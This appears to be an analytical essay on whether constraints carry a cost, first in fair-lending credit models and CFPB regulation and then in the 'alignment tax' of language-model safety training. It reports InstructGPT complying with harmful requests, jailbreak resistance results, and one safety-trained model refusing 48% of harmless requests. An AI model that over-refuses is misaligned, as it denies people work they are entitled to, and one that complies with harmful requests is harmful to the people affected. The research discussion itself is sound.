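Some lenders hardly searched. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit and application data, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. Another institution compared a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and rated the model low risk if the predicted gap between groups was no wider than the historical one. A model can pass this test and still refuse one group much more often than another.

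Other lenders searched for alternative models but rejected all those they found. Many modelers measure performance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers that a lender would refuse at any one cut-off. If a cut-off refuses 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, and no other cut-off separates them better, the statistic is 0.50. A vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 when their baseline model scored 0.50.

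The same vendor found this unfair, because lenders often let a model in use get 2.5% or even 5% worse before retraining it. A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is only 2%. The comparison is somewhat weaker than it looks, since a fairer model will also get worse with age, and the two losses may add up. But it suggests that some lenders reject fairer models over differences they would otherwise ignore.

A simple calculation shows why an executive might prefer good records to a fairer model. Suppose that an adverse finding by examiners would cost a bank $2 million, and that the chance of such a finding is 20% if the bank has no records. A search and a memo would cost $60,000 and reduce the chance to 5%, even if the bank keeps its original model. Also switching to a fairer model would reduce the chance to 1% but cost another $250,000 in profit.

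| | Search and memo | Lost profit | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no records | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Original model, with memo | $60,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Fairer model, with memo | $60,000 | $250,000 | $20,000 | $330,000 |

The bank does best by writing the memo and keeping the original model. Adopting the fairer model would be better than having no records, but the memo provides most of the legal protection at a much lower cost.

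More skeptical examiners could change the result. If they ran their own search and found the fairer model that the bank had passed over, the memo alone might reduce the chance of an adverse finding only to 15%. Relying on the memo would then cost a total of $360,000, and the bank would save $30,000 by switching to the fairer model. So the same legal standard can lead banks either to adopt fairer models or only to write longer memos, depending on how closely examiners look.

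The interviews therefore give premise two some support, because lenders believed good records made their models safer to use. But Black and colleagues report no case in which an examiner let a lender use a model more widely because it was fairer. The records helped lenders go ahead with models they already wanted to use.

### Methods that no regulator had approved

Most of the lenders that did search removed one variable at a time, though many interviewees thought this no longer worked on complex models. Researchers have developed better methods, but many use racial data during training, and lenders feared that this would count as disparate treatment. One vendor said that regulators "haven't fully signed off on" these methods. Lenders therefore kept using the weaker method, which examiners had accepted for years.

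Some companies went ahead despite regulators' silence. One engineer's company searched very widely for fairer models but used racial data only to compare models after training, a separation its lawyers were comfortable with. Another engineer's company trained neural networks against each other to reduce bias and found this far more effective than dropping variables. These companies were exceptions, and a list of approved methods might have ruled out what they did.

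One lender let its modelers submit a draft model to a tool that estimated the disparity without showing them anyone's race. But the lender limited how often they could use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could adjust the model in response to its estimates and so use racial data indirectly. The limit reduced the risk of disparate treatment but made a thorough search impossible.

Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to settle such questions, and one engineer said a number for the acceptable loss of accuracy would make the job easier. The popularity of the CFPB's method for estimating race suggests that lenders would have used better techniques if the agency had endorsed them. That would have been a permission effect, but it would have widened the choice of fairness methods, not the use of the lending model.

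### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart's 2017 no-action letter was close to advance permission. The CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation* explains that the agency's staff had "no present intent" to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, provided the company reported regularly on its lending and compliance. The letter didn't endorse any variable or technique.

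In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) called the first "very valuable in addressing regulatory uncertainties". Regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had not said what results would suggest an unjustified disparity in an AI model that used alternative data, so Upstart could not know whether it had done enough, however much it tested its model. It offered more testing and reporting than before in exchange for a renewal, and pointed to approval gains that had grown between 2018 and 2019.

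The CFPB issued the second letter, which had a 36-month term, on November 30, 2020. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), the CFPB itself promised in this letter not to act against Upstart for discrimination, whereas the first letter had described only its staff's intentions. The new letter also covered the CFPB's separate power over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. But Upstart had to notify the agency before making any significant change to its model.

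The duty to give notice was demanding because Upstart changed its model so often. By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables, and Upstart had released many minor versions and nine major ones in about six years, or one major version every eight months. If the CFPB had taken three months to review each major version, Upstart would have spent three of every eight months waiting to use an improvement it had already built.

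On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart responded by asking to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, so that it would expire on May 30 and the company could react quickly to changes in the market. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and terminated it in June (CFPB, 2022).

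In its order terminating the letter, the CFPB said it had not done the analysis needed to decide whether Upstart's model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Because the public might mistake the letter for an endorsement, the agency would have to monitor the model more rigorously to keep the letter in force. It agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent "quick business decisions".

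Upstart's agreement with the CFPB gave it legal cover in 2017 but slowed it down in 2022. The cover had probably become less valuable by then. In 2017 few lenders used models like Upstart's, and the CFPB's letter might have reassured a bank considering one. By 2021 Upstart's partners were making 1.3 million loans a year, worth $11.8 billion. Upstart kept lending after it gave up the letter, so the need for CFPB permission was not limiting its business by that point.

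It is hard to say how much the letter helped Upstart grow. Upstart argued that another letter would lead to wider adoption of models like its own, but it didn't name any bank that had joined because of the first one. The letter protected Upstart from only one regulator. Other regulators and private plaintiffs could still object, and the complaint that led to the monitorship came from an advocacy group while the first letter was in force.

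Upstart's history partly supports premise two, because a regulator, the CFPB, gave the company legal protection in exchange for testing and reporting. But the CFPB did so without establishing that the model was lawful, so the episode is poor evidence that gatekeepers wait for proof of fairness.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to reduce this sort of delay for medical devices. A manufacturer that expects to update its software can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its application to sell the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency's 2024 guidance for AI software asks for three things:

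- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it has to achieve
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors on lung scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of the tumors in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to look for heart disease too, it has to apply to the FDA again.

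A similar plan might have saved Upstart's no-action letter. The CFPB could have allowed Upstart to retrain its model and add certain kinds of variables whenever it liked, as long as every group's adverse impact ratio stayed above 0.90 and prediction error didn't rise. Upstart would have reported each change as it made it, and only a new kind of data would have needed a review. Unlike a single test before launch, these limits would also have applied after every retraining.

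But the CFPB would have had to choose those numbers, which regulators had avoided doing for decades. The plan also might not have covered the change that caused the trouble, because neither side could have listed the "significant number of new variables" years ahead unless Upstart already knew what data it would want.

The two agencies also have different powers. A manufacturer generally can't sell a new high-risk device until the FDA approves it, so a plan that speeds up later approvals is very valuable. A lender doesn't need the CFPB's approval to use a new model. Upstart could leave when review became inconvenient, while a device maker would have had to wait. Premise one is therefore much stronger for medical devices than for loans.

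### The rule that removed disparate impact

The federal government began to withdraw its demand for evidence well before it changed Regulation B. In 2025 the CFPB said in a memo that it would no longer base bias reviews or enforcement solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues note that this essentially ended its review of disparate impact. President Trump then ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate impact rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The order also required the Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to review its pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations, according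 to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims. It also limits the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit to words and images, so the ban does not cover, for example, decisions about where to open branches. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, which rules out their most direct way to offer better terms to a disadvantaged racial group.

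Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the first lawsuit against the rule, quotes the CFPB's reasons at length. The main reason is that the CFPB decided the best reading of the Act's text doesn't include disparate impact, and that it therefore didn't need to consider the Act's purpose.

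The CFPB also gave two practical reasons. It feared that lenders would avoid liability by balancing their results by race, which might violate the Constitution. It also thought the doctrine could deter lenders from adopting policies that would expand access to credit. Russell Vought, the agency's acting director, defended the proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* in January. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* quotes his argument that lenders should answer for "how they actually treat people", regardless of any disparities in their lending figures.

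### The critics' case

The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in 1971 when it recognized disparate impact in employment law. A 1976 Senate report on the Act cited that decision. In 1995 and 1997 Congress considered bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, but passed neither. This history favors the plaintiffs, but judges who look mainly at the text may give it little weight.

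The plaintiffs' best point on the practical questions is that the CFPB identified no lender that had balanced its results by race and no helpful policy that the doctrine had deterred. The interviews mostly support them about balancing, because lenders were so worried about using race that they hid it from their modelers, even though this often made the search for fairer models less effective. But a company that builds thousands of models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap does take race into account, and the CFPB could reasonably call that a form of balancing. The CFPB also could have made a stronger case that the doctrine deterred good policies, since Caro, Gillis and Nelson had shown how a focus on equal approval rates could discourage lenders from using helpful data, though their evidence came mostly from simulations too.

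Some of the opposition came from the industry. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart and the payments company Block, told the CFPB that disparate impact provides a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination" and could increase financial inclusion and lower prices. Companies rarely ask a regulator to keep a rule that restricts them. These companies may have believed that the rule made banks and investors more willing to trust new lending models, as the permission argument predicts. They may also have wanted to keep a rule that smaller competitors could less easily afford to follow. Upstart had given up its no-action letter four years earlier, and it apparently preferred a general duty to test for discrimination to having the CFPB review changes to its model.

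The Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce also warned, according to the plaintiffs, that lenders may stop looking for disparities because they fear the CFPB will treat any attempt to reduce one as illegal disparate treatment. That fear has some basis, because the new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for race if a lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. A lender that chose a model because it approved more Black applicants might have to explain its intentions.

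If examiners read the rule this way, the justification memo could become a liability. A record of a thorough search, which helped defend the bank under the old rule, might be the best evidence under the new one that the bank had considered race. Any strategy that depends on a gatekeeper's approval has this serious weakness, because the gatekeeper can reverse its opinion of a constraint that hasn't changed.

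### Two lawsuits against the rule

Two nonprofits, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. Besides the legal and practical arguments, they say the agency rushed the rule and that Vought had no lawful authority to issue it. To bring the case, they also have to show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown thinks the testing companies have the stronger claim of harm because they say they have already lost business (*CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, 2026).

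The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considered the case, so lenders have had to follow it since July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are scheduled until January 12, 2027, and predicts that the losing side will appeal. It says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB.

A second lawsuit followed on October 29, this time in Massachusetts, and it challenges all three parts of the rule. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and an association of community development groups. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

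The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later invalidates it, so a lender that followed this rule may have little to fear. That protection has limits, though, because the rule binds the CFPB but, as Black and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle what the Act itself means. Courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact, so a cautious bank might keep testing until the Supreme Court decides.

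### What state law still requires

Federal law still forbids disparate treatment in all lending, and Cooley warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, the risk of disparate-impact liability now comes mainly from state law.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. The model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said worked against Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2020, critics of Upstart had made a similar complaint about its use of colleges. Earnest admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and keep records of how it oversees them, the sort that federal examiners used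 to expect.

New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its civil rights agency adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers home lending, housing, employment and several other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on September 3, 2026. No judge had ruled when Romero (2026) reported on the case the next day in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

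According to the association, the New Jersey rule lets a challenger rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's actual applicants, and doesn't require the disparity to be large. The rule also makes a housing lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In 2024, Black, Koepke and colleagues had recommended only a duty to make a reasonable search for one, which is much easier than proving that none exists. Even the exhaustive method that Gillis and colleagues developed could prove this only for linear models and one set of data.

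The association argues that lenders can safely comply only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids. It also complains that lenders in several states may need a separate set of rules for New Jersey. Separate rules would add costs, but the effect on fairness could go either way. A national lender might decide that one tested model for the whole country is cheaper than two, and then New Jersey's rule would affect loans in other states. Or it might test only its New Jersey loans, or stop making loans there that are hard to defend.

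### What lenders have done since July

The first signs of how lenders would react came before the rule took effect. BLDS and SolasAI, the two testing companies in the Washington lawsuit, told the court in May that clients had cut their spending on testing. SolasAI also said that some potential clients had paused contract talks and that it had to delay raising money from investors. Both companies had an interest in making the damage look large, since they had to show harm to sue. But their account fits what interviewees had told Black and colleagues about why lenders test.

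It also fits the earlier calculation. If the chance of an adverse finding falls to a tenth of its old level, using the original model without any records costs the bank an expected $40,000. Writing the memo brings the total to $70,000, and adopting the fairer model brings it to $312,000. The bank no longer has a financial reason even to write the memo, unless a state regulator or a loan buyer wants to see one.

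Lenders can spend less on fairness tests without lending less fairly. If a bank's searches for fairer models never changed the model it used, ending them affects no applicants. Applicants lose more when searches end at one of the few lenders that compared thousands of models and used the fairest. A testing company's falling sales don't show which kind of lender has cut back, and some clients may have begun to do the work themselves.

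Researchers can't yet answer the question from loan data. Most loans made since July are too recent for anyone to know how many borrowers will default. Federal law requires lenders to report the race of mortgage applicants, but the figures for 2026 won't come out until 2027. Mortgages are also the loans that the rule affects least, because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. For personal loans and credit cards, researchers would need a lender's own records and would usually have to estimate each applicant's race.

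Comparing lending before and after July 21 would probably underestimate the effect. If examinations were the main reason for testing, lenders may have started to cut back in 2025, when the agencies stopped asking about disparate impact. A better study would follow individual lenders from 2024 onward and record when each one's regulator stopped asking, whether the lender kept searching for fairer models, and how its approvals changed. Lenders that kept testing only because their loan buyers wanted the results would be especially informative, because they would still be gaining permission by showing fairness after the federal government had stopped requiring it.

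## Whether alignment training makes language models more capable

If a constraint improved the model itself, developers would adopt it even if no gatekeeper widened the model's permitted scope, and the alignment tax would be negative. The lending studies offered little support for this, since the fairer models were mostly a little less accurate. The evidence from language models looks more promising, because the training that made them less toxic in the early 2020s also made them much more useful.

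### The argument for a negative tax

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. The result, called a base model, may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and most alignment training happens at this stage.

In their 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Cameron Berg and colleagues argued that a system can be more capable because of the properties that make it aligned. That would be better than the best case in LessWrong's wiki entry on the alignment tax, which is a tax of zero. Berg and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 was both safer and far more useful than its base model.

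They want a negative tax because they expect the money at stake to drive companies to build ever more capable AI, whatever anyone says. Companies would then always be under pressure to drop a safety method that reduces performance, while one that improves performance would spread even among companies that care nothing about safety. The best case they could imagine was a method that eliminated the risk of an AI catastrophe and improved capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

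Berg and colleagues gave three kinds of example: training on human feedback, feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and "prosocial" designs. Prosocial designs, the most speculative of the three, would give a system goals that include other people's welfare, perhaps by copying whatever produces empathy in human brains. Such a system would automatically predict how its actions affect others, which might make it a better collaborator and less inclined to harm anyone. A commenter objected that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at it if it also has to serve another. They replied that other people's goals should be part of the agent's own. This removes the conflict only by changing what counts as success, and someone who cared only about the original goal would still get less of it.

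A follow-up essay from February 2025, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Buyers who once needed a moral reason to choose solar now choose it to save money. The essay proposes that governments speed up a similar change in AI by giving grants, computing credits and preferential contracts to companies that use good alignment methods. It lists ten research papers as evidence that alignment methods can improve performance.

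The list of ten papers is weaker evidence than it looks. In one, a model generates, recombines and refines many candidate answers to planning problems, which improves the answers but has no obvious connection with safety. Another shows how to limit the damage that human feedback training does to a model's other abilities, so it is evidence that an alignment tax exists.

The comparison with solar power is also imperfect because buyers of solar power get ordinary electricity they can meter, while buyers of an aligned model can't easily tell how it will behave in untested situations. They can measure its performance within days, so competition will reward performance whether or not safety comes with it. One commenter made a similar point about the proposed subsidies, which companies could claim for ordinary capabilities research by calling it safety work.

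### What human feedback rewards

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of training on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. If the scores are 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.
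3. InstructGPT answered new prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and OpenAI adjusted InstructGPT to score higher. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

The procedure rewards whatever the contractors prefer, whether or not it is safe. OpenAI had them put helpfulness first when they judged training data. If a user asked for something harmful, InstructGPT would usually provide it.

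*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmfulness. Some workers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to get the model to say something harmful and marked the more harmful answer, so that the model could be trained away from such answers. Training on both sets of judgments produced a model that people found both helpful and much less harmful.

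### What step-by-step feedback rewards

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets the correct answer, 1/4. Training that rewards only correct final answers would reinforce this invalid method, which fails on most other fractions. Process supervision instead rewards each valid step of the reasoning, so the crossing-out would count as an error.

Process supervision could help with both capability and alignment, because sound steps lead to right answers more often and a person can check them. Berg and colleagues cited o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It did about four times better than its predecessor on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had never said whether it used process supervision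 to train o1. Step-KTO, which the follow-up essay lists, is a better example. It marks every step and the final answer right or wrong, and models trained with it became significantly more accurate on difficult mathematics.

Process supervision makes a model safer only if the grader, whether a person or a program, checks more than the logic. A grader that checks only whether each step follows from the last would give full marks to a valid plan for a burglary.

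### The first measurements, 2021 and 2022

Researchers at Anthropic expected little conflict between alignment and capability early on. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. OpenAI's results a few months later were more mixed. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompts included a few worked examples.

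| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | Human feedback plus original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Training on human feedback alone lowered all four scores. OpenAI reduced the losses by also training the model on text like GPT-3's original training data. This restored most of the lost performance, but not in every case. When the prompts contained no examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and recovered only to 15.2.

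Alignment training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several benchmarks but made it much more useful to people who wanted their questions answered. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

InstructGPT also became better at following harmful instructions. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when prompted to produce biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3.

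Bai and colleagues tested models of many sizes on seven benchmarks. Small models got worse after training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when given no examples and did about as well as before when given some. The same training raised the scores of large models that wrote code, even though the feedback contained hardly any code.

These gains may come mostly from bringing out abilities the base model already had. Bai and colleagues found that a base coding model did slightly better than the trained one when its prompt included a few good examples of code. Training would still be valuable to a user who doesn't know how to write such a prompt, but it wouldn't have added a new ability.

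### Losses in reasoning models

The evidence looked less favorable once developers began training models to reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, the responses were refusals after a short, fixed thought; in the other, they were longer chains of reasoning from the SafeChain dataset. They measured reasoning on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and safety by the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

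| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Direct refusals made the model almost perfectly safe on this test but erased all its gains from learning to reason. SafeChain lowered its score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. With SafeChain, a second reasoning model lost 1 point on the science questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third lost 8 points and became no safer.

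Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They trained the models for five rounds on safety examples alone, with no reasoning problems to maintain the earlier skill, and one of the two datasets taught the model to reason only briefly about everything. They suspect that the model trained on the other dataset, SafeChain, lost so little reasoning ability because the examples came from a closely related model and resembled its own way of reasoning. If so, part of the loss comes from training on unfamiliar text rather than from the safety content.

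Later work has tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability, so brevity alone can't explain the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such methods had reduced the loss, but a slight one remained.

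### Starting earlier

Alignment training can also begin before a model becomes an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked which of two options, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would choose.

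The ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the invented documents. On questions about topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after the usual assistant training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%.

Average performance on seven benchmarks fell by 4 points, or by 2 points if the documents came only near the end of training. With the documents present throughout, some scores fell further, from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physics. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version, so they can't say how much of this is chance. They call the loss minimal. It is small for such a large change in the models' choices, but those choices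 were between two written options, and picking the better one is much easier than behaving well.

### A result close to zero

In *SAVeR²* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues reported large gains in safety with almost no average loss in capability. When a model receives a harmful request, their method rewards it for using its reasoning to assess the danger, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, making the two agree, and offering some safe and useful advice. They train on mathematics, coding and other problems at the same time. When a safety update would make reasoning worse, they remove the conflicting part.

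| Parameters | Safety average, before and after | General average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the last model's original safety average, but its eight scores average 60.8.)

The rise in two of the three general averages is weak evidence of a negative tax, because the changes are small and the other training could explain them. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on a mathematics test, down from its starting score of 92.8%. With the problems included, it scored 93.1%. Safety training apparently lowered the score, and practice at mathematics made up for it. A model that got the same practice without the safety training might have scored higher still.

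The averages also hide two drawbacks. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test. It also refused 48% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5% before training. Extra training on such requests reduced this to 22% but slightly lowered safety scores. Mathematics problems don't look dangerous, so a benchmark made of them can't show whether a model has become too cautious to answer ordinary questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must involve a trade-off.

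The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, which became much better at recognizing danger in its reasoning but lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. Still, the trend in these studies is fairly clear. Careless safety training can ruin a reasoning model, while careful training lowers its scores by a few points or less. Nobody has yet isolated a capability gain that came from the safety part of the training.

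### A geometric account of the tax

Whether safety training helps or hurts a skill may depend on how the model represents safety and that skill in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Young tries to measure this with a "tax rate", the squared projection of the safety direction onto the space of capabilities.

The simplest case has one capability and two dimensions. Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* the capability direction, both of length one. Training shifts the activations by a vector *δ* of length at most *B*, a limit that stands for how far developers let training change the model. The shift improves safety by *v* · *δ* and changes the capability by *c* · *δ*. If *α* is the angle between *v* and *c*, the largest safety gain *S* that is compatible with a capability change *C* is

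*S* = *C* cos *α* + sin *α* √(*B*² − *C*²).

Take *v* = (1, 0), *c* = (−0.6, 0.8) and *B* = 10. The overlap *v* · *c* is −0.6, so the tax rate is 0.36. A developer who pursues only safety chooses *δ* = (10, 0), which improves safety by 10 and lowers the capability by 6. Choosing *δ* = (8, 6) instead improves safety by 8 and leaves the capability unchanged, since −0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 0. So the developer can get 80% of the possible safety gain without lowering the capability. In general, this share is the square root of one minus the tax rate.

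If *c* is instead (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is +0.6 and the tax rate is still 0.36, but the shift (10, 0) raises the capability by 6.

| Change in capability | Largest safety gain, overlap −0.6 | Largest safety gain, overlap +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| +6 | 2.8 | 10 |

Young's tax rate squares the overlap between the safety and capability directions. This discards the sign, so the same rate can describe a tax or a subsidy. Young shows separately that improving a capability can add to safety when the two directions partly agree, which is the negative tax in geometric form. But Young also writes that at a tax rate of 1, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, which is true only if the directions are opposed. If they coincide, the formula reduces to *S* = *C*, and safety and capability rise together.

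The sign matters in practice. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reduces the tax by projecting safety updates away from directions that would hurt general abilities. A method that always held capability fixed would do well in the first example, but in the second it would needlessly give up 2 units of safety and 6 of capability. Sun and colleagues avoid this loss by changing a safety update only when it conflicts with reasoning.

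Young's account is theoretical and includes no experiments. It assumes that:

- safety and capabilities really do correspond to straight directions in the activations
- training changes the model only slightly, so that these directions stay put
- average behavior is what matters, and not the worst case that an attacker could find
- someone has identified the right safety direction to begin with.

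Most of the difficulty is in the last assumption. A model can move a long way without losing capability along a direction that corresponds to polite refusals rather than safety.

Young predicts that larger models should have less of the overlap that exists only because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. With 40 unrelated capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, this overlap adds about 40/4,000, or 1%, to the tax rate. Translation and arithmetic should therefore become easier to protect as models grow. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Persuading and manipulating people take many of the same skills, so Young expects the tax on persuasive writing to remain however large models become.

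The early results only partly fit Young's prediction. Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax shrank and then disappeared as models grew. But in OpenAI's experiments, training on human feedback alone lowered translation quality by 9.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.5 at 6 billion and 13.4 at 175 billion. Young's prediction concerns the overlap of directions, and OpenAI was training mostly for helpfulness, so this isn't a clean test. A proper test would measure the directions before training, then check which skills get worse.

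### Did safety produce the gain?

Readers of the 2024 essay objected most often to its main example, training on human feedback. They argued that this training usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the improvement could come entirely from helpfulness. One commenter thought that telling the raters to ignore harmlessness would probably make a model more capable. Berg and colleagues accepted that it may be too simple to call a whole technique a negative tax when a small change to it could produce a misaligned model.

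The evidence supports the commenter. InstructGPT's appeal came mostly from training that prioritized helpfulness and allowed it to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic's separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness show that the two goals conflict. A reward model trained on only one of them did worse than chance at picking the better answer on the other. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in their largest.

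The answer depends partly on what "alignment" means. If it means doing what users intend, then following instructions is alignment, and InstructGPT is a clear case of a negative alignment tax. That result is unsurprising, since "useful" and "aligned" then mean nearly the same thing. If alignment means not helping with a burglary or a bomb, the gain came from something else in the same training. People who worry about catastrophic risk care mainly about the second meaning.

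### A method with two uses

Some readers argued that a technique can serve both safety and capability even if safety still takes extra work. Suppose an AI agent predicts the consequences of each action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more effective. Checking whether it will hurt anyone uses the same prediction process but takes a little longer. Berg and colleagues replied that they meant a stronger kind of technique, one that inherently improves both, so that even a greedy company would have to adopt it. They haven't shown that one exists, and it might be hard to find because a company can usually keep the part that improves capability and drop the part that improves safety, as it could with the agent's two checks.

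Another commenter said that spending on alignment should be compared with the best other use of the money. If a lab spends $10 million on alignment and its model improves by 2 points, but spending the same sum on computing power would have improved it by 5, the alignment tax is 3 points. Berg and colleagues answered that some alignment methods may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. This is possible, and the wide adoption of human feedback suggests it was once true of helpfulness training, but it would have to be shown again for each new method.

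### Safe AI and unsafe AI

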